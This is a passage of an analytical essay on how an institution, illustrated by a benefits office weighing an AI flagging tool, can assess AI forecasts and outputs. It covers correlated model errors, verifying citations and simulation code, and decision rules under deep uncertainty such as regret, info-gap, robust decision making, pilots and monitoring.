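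Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, describes several other gaps. One is in answering conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. About a year ago, the institute found that AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters, but they hadn't yet measured this again.

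Causal questions are even harder, and they are usually what an office wants answered. Suppose a bot forecasts that benefits offices that adopt a flagging tool will have longer delays next year. It could be right because offices with growing backlogs are the ones that buy such tools. The forecast would then be accurate without showing whether the tool causes delays. The institute is trying to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a benefits office.

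The strangest gap in forecasting ability is AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. As a recent example, Astral Codex Ten mentions that this summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts think this is a single correlated mistake rather than a lasting weakness. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well elsewhere, fails for AI. Either way, an office should be wary of asking a bot how good the office's flagging tool will be in three years.

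### When several models agree

Asking more models may not solve these problems. Suppose ten models forecast next winter's claims and all come out close to 14,000. Their agreement is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but it may add little to a single forecast if they tend to go wrong together.

Suppose the ten are equally accurate, each with an error of variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of an average of n forecasts has two parts, one from each forecast's own error and one from the pairs that err together:

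[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If ten forecasts are independent, r is 0 and the variance of their average is 10% of a single forecast's. At r = 0.6, it is 64%, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks by only a fifth. Asking another ninety models would hardly help, because the variance can never fall below 60%. The formula also assumes that the forecasts are right on average. If all ten miss a coming recession, they will all be too low, and averaging won't remove that shared error.

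Different AI models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and an office will usually give every model the same documents. Ten answers from one model are presumably even more likely to share errors.

The value of 0.6 for r is an illustration, not a measurement of current models. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used one company's model to check the work of another company's models, warn that different model families may make similar errors, but they didn't measure how often. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, compared with 0.26 for the ten best. This gap shows that adding more bots can make a team worse, but it doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because many of the 274 are weaker forecasters.

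The office can measure r, the correlation between two tools' errors, on its own claims. Suppose each tool gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on 100 of 1,000 rechecked claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 claims. If staff find that both are wrong on 64, the correlation is (0.064 − 0.1²)/(0.1 × 0.9), which is 0.6. When these tools agree, they are right 93% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 90% accuracy of either tool alone and below the 99% expected if their errors were independent.

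A second opinion is worth more when it comes from a different kind of source. Calling the claimant's employer will probably do more to settle whether a payslip is genuine than asking a third model.

### What staff can check for themselves

An office doesn't need to know how reliable a tool is if it can check the output directly. This is much easier for some outputs than for others:

| AI output | An affordable check | What could still be wrong |
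|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Software verifies every step | The formal statement may not match the question people had in mind |
| Citation | Someone opens the source and reads the passage | The tool may have left out sources that disagree |
| Simulation code | Staff run it on cases with known answers | The simulation may omit something important |
| Strategy | Staff check its facts and arithmetic | Nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out |
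| Forecast for 2040 | Staff check the reasons behind it | The answer is years away |

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave 7%. Its reasons included a 2025 trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light had not significantly reduced infections. Anyone can look up that trial, but not whether all the reasons together justify 7% rather than 2% or 20%. Waiting until 2040 won't settle it either, since a single outcome is compatible with all three numbers. The AI also pointed out that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so people may disagree about whether infections halved.

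Three pieces of AI-assisted research show how thoroughly such work can be checked. The first, RAND's report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is mostly machine-written. Sarma and colleagues explain that the lead researcher supplied outlines, language models from three companies drafted the text, and the team corrected it over dozens of rounds. The drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. Some passages were out of date or expressed more confidence than the sources did. Finally, every coauthor separately checked every reference, partly with language models and partly without.

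That check is thorough for what was in the drafts but weaker at catching omissions, because a paper that no model mentioned leaves no footnote to look up. The researchers relied on their own knowledge of the field to fill such gaps, and they acknowledge that the models may share blind spots. They also call the citation errors occasional but give no count, so another office can't use their experience to estimate how many errors to expect in its own drafts.

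Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents screened 15,495 records for it, kept 2,403 for a full reading and extracted figures from 420 papers. Rechecking everything would have taken too much work, so the researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a "sanity check". They also had a model from another company audit 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their decisions after a full reading, where the mismatches came from papers it couldn't open. It found no errors in the extracted figures it checked.

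No errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but by the same calculation as for the office's 300 claims, up to about 10% of the 420 papers, or around 40, could still contain a wrong figure. This bound also assumes that the auditing model would have noticed an error, which is less certain if the two model families misread tables in the same way. Small samples are even less useful for estimating how many papers the agents missed. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records, and if it was wrong about 1% of them, the analysis is missing about 130 papers.

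Code is easier to test, because staff can run it. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain descriptions of planning problems into computer simulations. In one, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake. Pollution next year depends on pollution this year, X:

next year's X = X + the town's emissions + X^q/(1 + X^q) − bX + natural inflow

The fraction is the pollution that the lake recycles from its own sediment, and bX is the pollution it removes naturally. Above a certain threshold, the lake recycles pollution faster than it removes it and can't recover.

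The researchers compared each description of the simulation with a checklist, then ran three kinds of test on the code. Unit tests check one calculation at a time, property tests check general rules (such as that a ruined lake stays ruined if nobody intervenes), and scenario tests compare whole runs with expected results. The unit tests found three faults in the lake simulation. The code looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of fixed ones, drew the natural inflow from a wrongly programmed distribution, and miscalculated the threshold because its search method was faulty. In a second simulation of an electricity market, a property test found a mistake in how the market accepted bids. ChatGPT fixed all these faults when the researchers pointed them out.

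The threshold error could have been serious, since a town that stays under the wrong threshold could still ruin its lake, but it is very easy to catch. With the study's values of b = 0.42 and q = 2, the right threshold is about 0.54. Anyone can confirm this by putting 0.54 into the formula, which gives about 0.23 for both recycling and removal.

However, both problems were hypothetical, and the researchers already had a full description of each to check the results against. When they gave ChatGPT a shorter description of the electricity market, the first version lacked several parts, including the penalty for delivering too little power, and the researchers had to add them. A benefits office that asked for a simulation of its own queue would have no full description to check against, so the simulation could leave out claimants who give up after a delay and still pass every test.

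### Forecasts as scenarios or as probabilities

A long-range forecast may be impossible to check, but an institution still has to plan for the years it covers. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". Defence planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely if it is plausible and would do great harm, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to treat AGI this way. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly. And people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may not be on long-term, vague ones.

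Planners also can't decide what to do from a bare probability, because they can't infer from a 20% chance of some event whether a given action would change it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead. That makes sense, but AI forecasters did noticeably worse on conditional questions than on others when the institute last tested them.

The case for using probabilities is that planners can't really avoid them. An office that spends a tenth of its contingency budget on one scenario has made a judgment about how likely it is, and so has an office that dismisses a scenario as implausible. Writing the number down lets other people dispute it and check later whether such numbers tend to be right. Forecasts used to be expensive enough to justify doing without them. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and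 take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers already include hedge funds and the British government, although its account comes mostly from the firms that sell the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those firms, concedes that a probability alone isn't much use to someone with a decision to make. He thinks AI could fill that gap by quickly explaining why an outcome is likely and working through many alternatives.

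Checking whether the forecaster has a record on similar questions mostly resolves the disagreement. Suppose a bot gives a 35% chance of a surge in claims next month. Temporary staff would cost £40,000 and would prevent £200,000 of harm if the surge came, so hiring them is worthwhile if the chance is above 20%. If the bot's earlier monthly forecasts show that surges followed 25% to 45% of the time when it gave about 35%, the office should hire despite the imprecision, because the whole range is above 20%.

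Keeping that record takes some care, since a forecast can change what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe this for AI, where optimistic forecasts attract money that speeds up development. In the office, a forecast of long delays might lead managers to hire staff, which would prevent the delays and make the forecast look wrong. Scoring the bot on the number of claims that arrive is safer, because hiring doesn't affect that number.

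The office has no record to look at for the number of claims in 2040. The bot's 35% could as easily be 5% or 70%, and the 20% threshold lies inside that range. The office can still use the bot's output as a scenario. If the bot describes a future where a new law doubles the number of people who can claim, managers can work out how long claimants would wait with the present staff and what it would take to shorten that wait.

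## Choosing when no one can agree on the probabilities

By now the benefits office could have tested its flagging tool, run it in shadow mode and watched caseworkers use it. The office still wouldn't know how likely the tool is to go wrong next year, because each update changes the tool, and the supplier, the caseworkers and the tenants' group would give different odds. But it can't avoid deciding, because carrying on as before is also a decision.

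Decision theorists set out such a choice as a table with a row for each option and a column for each future. These invented figures show the office's net benefit over a year, in millions of pounds, compared with its present method:

| Option | The tool works as tested | Staff over-rely on it | It fails unnoticed for one group after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice with sampled checks | 6 | 3 | −4 |
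| Let the tool decide | 10 | 2 | −30 |

Refusing the tool yields zero in every future because nothing changes. Automatic decisions save the most work if the tool performs well. If staff over-rely on it, automatic decisions lose more than advice does, because the people who read claimants' extra documents also assume that the flag was right. In the last future, an update makes the tool fail, for example by wrongly flagging many people with severe disabilities, and no one notices for months. If the flags are only advice, caseworkers and sampled checks limit the damage.

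### What each rule recommends

The most cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are 0, −4 and −30, so under this rule the office should refuse the tool. Maximin uses no other numbers in the table, so the office would still refuse if advice could yield 600 million instead of 6. Maximin makes sense where any loss would be ruinous, but an office that can absorb a loss of 4 million gives up a lot to avoid one.

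Another rule, minimax regret, is based on how much better the office could have done. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded. For example, if the tool works as tested, the best option yields 10 and advice yields 6, so advice has a regret of 4.

| Option | Works as tested | Over-reliance | Unnoticed failure | Largest regret |
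|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the tool | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Advice with sampled checks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Let the tool decide | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Advice has the smallest maximum regret. In any of the three futures, an office that chose advice will be at most 4 million worse off than if it had chosen the best option for that future.

The office could also set a floor and reject any option that falls below it in any future. This is called satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough rather than the best. If the office has reserves of 5 million, it might set the floor at −5. Refusal and advice would then pass, but letting the tool decide would fail. The floor doesn't determine which of the two remaining options to choose.

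Two older rules use rough weights. Laplace's rule treats all futures as equally likely, which gives averages of 0 for refusal, about 1.7 for advice and −6 for letting the tool decide. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, with more weight on the best case if the chooser is more optimistic. Under Hurwicz's rule, letting the tool decide scores highest only if the office puts more than 87% of the weight on the best case.

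So the office can use the same table to make a reasonable case for refusing the tool or for using it for advice, depending on the decision rule. To justify letting the tool decide, the office would have to be quite optimistic or have good evidence that the unnoticed failure is unlikely.

### Which side of 11%

Expected value shows how unlikely the failure would have to be. It multiplies what an option yields in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. Suppose everyone accepts a 15% chance of over-reliance, and call the chance of an unnoticed failure q. The chance that the tool works as tested is then 0.85 − q, and the expected values in millions are:

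advice: 6(0.85 − q) + 3(0.15) − 4q = 5.55 − 10q

letting the tool decide: 10(0.85 − q) + 2(0.15) − 30q = 8.8 − 40q

Letting the tool decide beats advice only if 30q is less than 3.25, which means that q is below about 11%. Here is what that implies for four parties who disagree about q:

| Party | Its estimate of q | Expected value of advice | Expected value of letting the tool decide |
|---|---|---|---|
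| Supplier | 2% | 5.35 | 8.0 |
| Finance department | 5% | 5.05 | 6.8 |
| Caseworkers | 15% | 4.05 | 2.8 |
| Tenants' group | 30% | 2.55 | −3.2 |

The tenants' group thinks failure is twice as likely as the caseworkers do, but they don't need to resolve that disagreement here because both estimates favour advice. The supplier and the finance department don't need to resolve theirs either. All four need to agree only on whether q is above or below 11%, which is much easier than agreeing on its value.

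They might still not manage it. By the same calculation as for a perfect test result, the supplier would need about 27 years of use without such a failure, added up across comparable offices, to bring the 95% upper bound below 11%. Those years would have to be independent, and they aren't if every office gets the same update on the same day. Someone would also have had to look for the failures, since unnoticed ones aren't reported.

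The 11% line also depends on the other numbers. If s is the chance of over-reliance, the line is at (4 − 5s)/30, which is about 13% when s is zero and 8% when s is 30%. Someone who puts q at 2% or 30% therefore doesn't need to know s very precisely. The line is more sensitive to the loss of 30 million. If the tenants' group persuaded the office to count that harm as 60 million, the line would drop to about 5%, and the finance department's estimate would be right at the line.

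People can also accept every number and still disagree about how much risk to take. Kunreuther, Heal and Allen recommend robust methods for climate policy partly for this reason. Refusal has a higher expected value than advice only if q is above about 56%, but the tenants' group could reasonably favour refusal at 30% because its members would bear most of the loss.

Engineers planning for climate change use the same idea of a dividing line. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers started with the goal of meeting demand in full with at least 95% reliability in any year, rather than with a detailed climate forecast. They then calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss this goal. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough",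 so climate scientists had to estimate only the probability of each group.

Helgeson points out that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a severe one, so planners can no longer tell how bad a shortfall would be. Similarly, the benefits office's "fails unnoticed" could mean 50 late payments or 5,000. Helgeson adds that a dividing line drawn for one policy may be wrong for another.

### Robust decision making

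Three futures are too few to represent everything that could happen. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses computer models to examine hundreds or thousands of futures. The method is meant to find a robust option, one that does acceptably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of those futures. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that policy advice based on predictions can undermine trust when the world is this hard to predict.

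The parties begin by framing the decision together. They list four things:

| Part of the frame | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties, which the office doesn't control | The yearly cost of over-reliance, the harm a failure does each month, and the months before anyone notices it |
| Levers, which it does control | How to use the flags, how many claims to recheck and from which groups |
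| Relationships, which connect the two to results | A formula or computer model |
| Measures of success | Yearly net benefit, with a floor of −5 million |

Next, analysts run each option through many futures. A very simple model of advice with sampled checks could be:

net benefit = 6 − r − h × m

Here r is the cost of over-reliance, h is the monthly harm from a failure (both in millions), and m is the number of months before anyone notices the failure. Suppose the analysts try r at 0, 1, 2 and 3; h at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2; and m at every whole number from 1 to 12. Advice falls below the floor in 64 of the resulting 240 futures.

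The analysts then look for what those 64 futures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. Larger studies use an algorithm for this. Here, 56 of the 240 futures have a failure that does at least 1.5 million of harm a month and lasts at least six months. Advice misses the floor in 52 of those 56. This description leaves out 12 of the 64 bad futures, but it is short enough for managers to remember and act on. It doesn't include over-reliance because the cost of over-reliance matters much less than how long a failure lasts.

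Finally, the parties revise the option. The office could recheck extra claims from each vulnerable group every month, so that it notices a failure within three months. If this costs 0.5 million a year, the worst result in the model is 5.5 − 3 − 2 × 3, or −3.5 million, which is above the floor. The parties then put the revised option through the same test, with someone trying to make it fail. If half the staff who do the rechecks are off sick and a failure lasts six months, the loss could reach 9.5 million. The office might then protect the hours for rechecking, or decide in advance when it would stop using the flags.

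Real studies have the same structure but are much larger. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes one by Robalino and Lempert on cutting greenhouse gases. The study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two. Its model simulated many producers that chose energy technologies and affected the economy in turn. The model had far too many uncertain inputs for the researchers to try every combination, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 plausible futures to represent the rest. They measured each policy's regret across these futures and identified the five inputs that mattered most.

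Robalino and Lempert found that the better policy depended on the likelihood of climate damage and of certain market problems, such as producers learning about a new technology only after others adopt it. The combination did better than the tax alone if both were at least moderately likely, and the tax alone did better if both were unlikely. They drew this boundary, a two-dimensional version of the office's 11% line, on a map with one probability on each axis, so readers could find their own beliefs on it.

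Some of these choices need very little computing. In slides on the website of CSPO, an American research centre for science policy, Lempert considers whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its terminals against an extreme rise in sea level. The terminals are high enough that only an extreme rise would threaten them. Strengthening them during the next scheduled upgrade is a certain cost, but doing it between upgrades would cost much more. If it cost ten times as much, for example, strengthening them at the next upgrade would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing it before the following one was above 10%.

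The process of adding possible futures and revising options has no natural stopping point. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, uses the example of a flood wall and suggests repeating the cycle until planners understand their options and the trade-offs between them, though someone still has to decide when they do.

### Info-gap theory

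Robust decision making doesn't need a best guess, because analysts spread the futures they consider over the whole plausible range. Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong it could be before the result becomes unacceptable. *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, from the Israeli university Technion, puts the question as "how much can my data and models err" while the design still gives an adequate result.

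Suppose the office's best guess for q is 5%, the chance of over-reliance is still 15%, and managers require an expected benefit of at least 3 million. Advice meets this requirement until q reaches 25.5%, so the guess can be 20.5 percentage points too low. Advice is more robust than letting the tool decide, which meets the requirement only until q reaches 14.5%, a margin of 9.5 points.

The answer depends on the requirement, though. If managers required 6 million, advice would fail even if q were zero, while letting the tool decide would pass as long as q was 7% or less. The two options are equally robust at a requirement of about 4.5 million. A high requirement therefore favours the riskier option, and managers should know this before they set one.

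Info-gap theory also has a counterpart to robustness called opportuneness, which is how much an option could gain from good surprises. Letting the tool decide does better on this measure. If q were zero, it would be worth 8.8 million, compared with 5.55 million for advice.

One critic, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) that the analysis can leave out vast regions of the uncertainty. In the office's example, the margin for letting the tool decide ends at 14.5%, and what happens at 40% has no effect on it. Two options with the same margin would therefore get the same rating, even if one lost a little beyond that point and the other lost everything. This is a serious problem if the best guess is poor, as it often will be under deep uncertainty. But if the best guess is fairly good and the office mainly wants to know how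 much error it can tolerate, info-gap theory gives a quick and useful answer.

*Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) describes info-gap as a local method and robust optimisation as a global one. Robust decision making is global in the same sense. But a global search covers only the range that analysts give it. If the analysts had assumed that someone would notice any failure within four months, advice would have passed in every future they tried.

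### Is uncertainty ever deep?

Many decision theorists think all this is unnecessary. Mogensen and Thorstad take the philosopher John Broome as an example. He accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine exact probabilities, but his advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values" and then maximise expected value. Applied to the office, the argument is:

1. The office can always make a best guess at the probability of each future, even if the evidence is thin.
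2. Once it has probabilities, expected value is the best-founded rule for choosing.
3. So it should use its best guesses and choose the option with the highest expected value.

Supporters can add that the choice implies a probability, as a contingency budget does. With the table's numbers, an office that chooses advice over automatic decisions acts as if it put q above 11%.

Mogensen and Thorstad present the main reply, which is that an option can be best on the office's guess but terrible on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. If managers guess that q is 8%, letting the tool decide looks 0.85 million better than advice, but it is 4.25 million worse if q is really 25%.

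That reply isn't decisive. A supporter of expected value can say that a best guess of 8% already allows for the possibility of 25% or 2%. If 8% is the right average, the gains still outweigh the losses on average. To resist the argument, the office has to either doubt that anyone can defend 8% as the right average or give more weight to avoiding large losses than expected value does.

The first kind of doubt has philosophical support. Mogensen and Thorstad quote James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, who holds that incomplete or ambiguous evidence calls for similarly imprecise opinions. On this view, even a perfect reasoner with the office's evidence would not settle on 8%. Asking for an exact figure would be like asking for someone's height to the thousandth of a millimetre, when every breath changes it by more than that.

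An institution has a simpler reason for doubt, because its members may disagree. Each of the four parties may have an exact probability in mind while the office as a whole has none, so uncertainty can be deep for the institution even if it never is for any single member. The office could average their estimates of q, which gives 13% and favours advice. But if it leaves out the tenants' group, the average is about 7%, which favours letting the tool decide. Whoever chooses which parties to include, and how much weight each one gets, may therefore decide the outcome. An individual could use Broome's argument to choose, but a divided group would still have to settle whose best guess to use.

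### Working with a range of probabilities

The office could keep a set of probabilities instead of picking one. Suppose the parties agree only that q is between 3% and 25%. The expected value is then between 3.05 and 5.25 million for advice, and between −1.2 and 7.6 million for letting the tool decide.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing with such a set of probabilities. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one of them, so it allows both advice and letting the tool decide. A strict rule allows only an option that is best under all of them, and neither option is. A cautious rule chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which here is advice.

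Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities, and they object that these rules give a few members too much power. Under the permissive rule, one member can get an option approved against everyone else's judgment, and under the strict rule, one member can block it. Under the cautious rule, only the most pessimistic member's judgment counts.

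Under robust satisficing, an institution considers every probability in the set and chooses the option that is good enough across the largest part of it. If good enough means an expected benefit of at least 3 million, advice qualifies across the whole range from 3% to 25%, while letting the tool decide qualifies only up to 14.5%, about half the range.

### Hidden probabilities

There is another objection to the word "half." Saying that an option does well on half the range, or in most futures, requires some way to measure how much each part counts. Weights that add up to one behave a lot like probabilities, so the method seems to rely on the probabilities its users say they don't have.

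Starr's domain criterion, a rule from the 1960s that Lempert has cited as an inspiration, makes the weights explicit. It considers every way to assign probabilities to the futures, gives all those assignments equal weight, and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. In the office's table, advice is best under about 66% of the assignments, refusal under 23% and letting the tool decide under 11%. But if the weights represent how likely each assignment is to be correct, they imply ordinary probabilities. Each future's probability, averaged over all the assignments, is one third, as in Laplace's rule. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this form of the objection to the statistician Leonard Savage.

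They offer a possible answer to this problem. If Joyce is right that none of the exact probabilities in the set is correct, a weight on one of them can't be the probability that it is correct, so the weights don't imply how likely each future is. They aren't sure how persuasive this argument is, and they note that people who use these methods often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The argument also doesn't help an analyst who counts futures instead of sets of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

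The office can avoid much of the trouble by not treating counts of futures as evidence of likelihood. Advice missed the floor in 64 of the 240 futures, or 27%. If the analysts had tried failures of up to six months instead of twelve, advice would have missed the floor in 7 of 120, or 6%. Neither figure is the chance of a bad year. Advice misses the floor under the same condition in both sets, when r + h × m is more than 11. The analysts can report that condition and let each party judge how likely it is.

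The choice of futures matters even for rules that use no weights. If the supplier persuaded the office to leave the unnoticed failure out of the original table, the largest regret would be 10 for refusal, 4 for advice and 1 for letting the tool decide. Omitting a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Conversely, someone could block any option by inventing a terrible enough future for it.

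No list of futures is neutral, but the parties can at least argue about one openly. Each party should be able to add a future and explain how it could happen, and the analysts can then check whether the choice changes. If it does, the parties know which future to argue about. This doesn't protect them from a future that none of them has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad mention, without endorsing, the argument that an option that holds up in many known futures is also more likely to hold up in unknown ones. That is plausible only if the unknown futures resemble the known ones.

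### Options that nobody wants

Another weakness of regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an insurer offers the office a policy that costs 11 million a year and pays 22 million if an audit finds that the tool failed for a group. Advice with this insurance would yield −5 if the tool works as tested, −8 if staff over-rely on it and 7 if it fails unnoticed. The largest regret for this option is 15, so an office that minimises regret won't choose it.

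But the best possible result under an unnoticed failure is now 7 instead of 0. This raises the largest regret of advice from 4 to 11, while the largest regret of refusal stays at 10. The office should now refuse the tool because of a policy it does not intend to buy. A supplier or a rival department could exploit this by proposing options just to influence the ranking.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the problem to a spoiler in an election. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax then wins with 40%. The same thing can happen under Starr's criterion, where each assignment of probabilities counts only towards the option that does best under it. This matters in policy analysis because analysts can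 divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

Their remedy is a fixed threshold. If each voter approves every option that meets the same absolute standard, adding an option can't change how many approvals the others get. In the office's table, refusal and advice still meet the floor of −5 million after the insurance offer is added, and letting the tool decide still falls below it.

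Lempert and colleagues recommend regret because officials don't want to have chosen something that looks foolish next to the alternatives. This is a real concern for a manager who has to explain the choice to Parliament, but Mogensen and Thorstad think spoilers matter more. They add that regret doesn't capture how bad a catastrophe is when nobody could have avoided it. For example, if every option cost the office 30 million, each would have a regret of zero.

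Regret still seems useful for comparing options on a short list the parties have already agreed on. The office could first remove the options that fall below the floor, then compare the regrets of those that remain, as long as nobody can add to the list afterwards.

### Why settle for good enough?

One problem with a fixed threshold is that it gives the office no reason to choose the better of two acceptable options.

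The usual defence of satisficing, from the economist Herbert Simon, is about search. Someone selling a house may take the first good offer because waiting for a better one takes time. But that defence doesn't apply when all the options are already known, as they are here. An office that can compare refusal, advice and automatic decisions side by side saves no search time by ignoring the differences between them.

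Mogensen and Thorstad therefore defend the threshold as a way to combine many conflicting assessments, and the main argument for it is that it resists spoilers. They also suggest treating it as a necessary but not sufficient condition. An option must meet it to stay on the list, but the office can use other grounds to choose among the options that remain. With the floor at −5 million, the office could reject automatic decisions and then prefer advice to refusal because advice has the higher expected value for anyone who puts q below 56%.

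They acknowledge that this defence has limits. Approval voting may be better than letting each voter name one favourite, but some other voting methods resist spoilers fairly well without any threshold. The office also needs a basis for its threshold, because the choice changes the result. At −3 million the office would have to refuse the tool, and at −30 million every option would pass. A figure tied to something concrete, such as the office's reserves or a legal limit on late payments, is easier to defend than one managers choose after seeing the table.

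### Methods that suit an institution

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad gives a broader defence of robust decision making, info-gap theory and scenario planning. He argues that they are heuristics for institutions, not new theories of what makes a decision right. A heuristic is a practical method that leaves out some information to reach a good decision with reasonable time and effort.

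Even if Broome's argument shows that the right action is always the one with the highest expected value, calculating expected value may not be the best way to find it. Thorstad compares this to family life, where people who helped their relatives only after calculating the benefits would probably make colder and worse families than people who acted out of love. Similarly, an office might get better results by checking where its plans would fail than by putting a probability on everything.

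He gives three reasons to expect this under deep uncertainty. A full probabilistic model good enough to compete would be enormously expensive. Reputable consultants will often refuse to build one because they can't make it reliable. And a complicated model can perform worse than a simple one when there is little data, because it fits accidental patterns that don't recur.

The methods also suit how institutions work. A shopper can quickly decide what counts as a good enough apple, but a committee may struggle to agree even on what to measure. Robust decision making gives the committee a procedure for choosing what to measure and for generating and revising options. Thorstad argues that much of the value lies in the steps before the final decision rule, though the rule itself may be old. This is also Thorstad's answer to critics such as Sniedovich, who say that info-gap theory is just maximin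 under another name.

Planners used some of these ideas in the Thames Estuary 2100 project to decide how to protect London from flooding for the next century. They could leave historic districts exposed by building walls too low, or waste billions of pounds by building them too high. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so they supplemented traditional decision analysis with methods for deep uncertainty.

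The project is a good example of how institutions use the methods, but nobody can yet say whether its decisions were right. Mogensen and Thorstad had raised this difficulty a little earlier. If these methods are heuristics, they need a record of good results, and no such record exists for choices about the next century. Evidence that traditional forecasting has often failed doesn't show that robust decision making does better. Studies so far mostly examine how people use and perceive the methods, not how the resulting decisions turned out.

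The benefits office is in a better position than the Thames planners, because it will learn within a year or two whether payments were late and whether the rechecks caught a failure. Several offices could use different methods to make the same kind of choice and compare the results. A small office may not be able to afford much modelling, and Thorstad himself says these methods are too expensive for low-stakes choices. But it can draw up a table of three options and three futures in an afternoon, and most of the argument will probably be about the −30.

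## Adopting in stages and keeping the ability to stop

In the benefits office's table, letting the tool decide loses £30 million if an update makes it fail for one group. Suppose that figure covers a full year of failure. An office that noticed after a month and could switch the tool off the same day would lose far less, so the value of an option depends partly on what the office can still do after choosing it.

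An office that uses the flags as advice for a year gets that year's benefit and stays free to give the tool more authority later, or none. That freedom is worth money if what the office learns during the year changes what it does next.

Suppose, for the sake of calculation, that the parties agree on a 65% chance that the tool works as tested, a 15% chance that staff over-rely on it and a 20% chance of an unnoticed failure. The expected yearly benefit is then £3.55 million for using the tool as advice, £0.8 million for letting it decide and nothing for refusing it. Someone who knew which future was coming would let the tool decide in the first (£10 million), take its advice in the second (£3 million) and refuse it in the third (£0), for an average of £6.95 million. Perfect foresight is therefore worth £3.40 million a year (6.95 − 3.55), which is the most that any pilot or forecast about these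 three futures can be worth.

If a year of advice revealed which future the office was in, and that future continued, the office could expect 3.55 million in the first year and 6.95 million in the second, a total of 10.5 million. If the office learned nothing from the first year, it could expect 7.1 million over the two years.

### What a pilot is worth

A three-month pilot with caseworkers can show whether they over-rely on the flags, but it can't reveal a failure caused by an update the supplier hasn't written yet. Suppose the pilot detects over-reliance perfectly. If it finds some, using the tool for advice is worth 3 million and letting it decide is worth 2 million. If it finds none, the chance of a later failure rises slightly, to about 24%, and advice is worth 3.65 million while letting the tool decide is worth 0.59 million. The office chooses advice either way, so the pilot adds no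 value.

The same pilot is worth £150,000 to the finance department, which puts the chance of failure at 5% and would otherwise let the tool decide. The pilot has a 15% chance of finding over-reliance, in which case switching to using the tool only for advice would gain £1 million. The department would therefore pay £100,000 for the pilot, although the caseworkers, who put the chance of failure at 15%, would consider it a waste.

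A real pilot is still worth running because it also turns up problems that nobody put in the table, such as flags that arrive after the payment has gone out. But if the office's main worry is a later update to the tool, a successful pilot gives it little reason to let the tool decide.

### What monitoring is worth

Monitoring addresses the failure that the pilot misses. Let m be the number of months between the start of a failure and the moment the office switches the tool off. If losses build up evenly over the year and end at the switch-off, the expected values in millions are:

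letting the tool decide: 6.8 − 0.2 × (30/12)m = 6.8 − 0.5m

advice: 4.35 − 0.2 × (4/12)m = 4.35 − 0.067m

| Months until switch-off | Advice | Letting the tool decide |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.55 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 3.95 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.30 |
| 1 | 4.28 | 6.30 |

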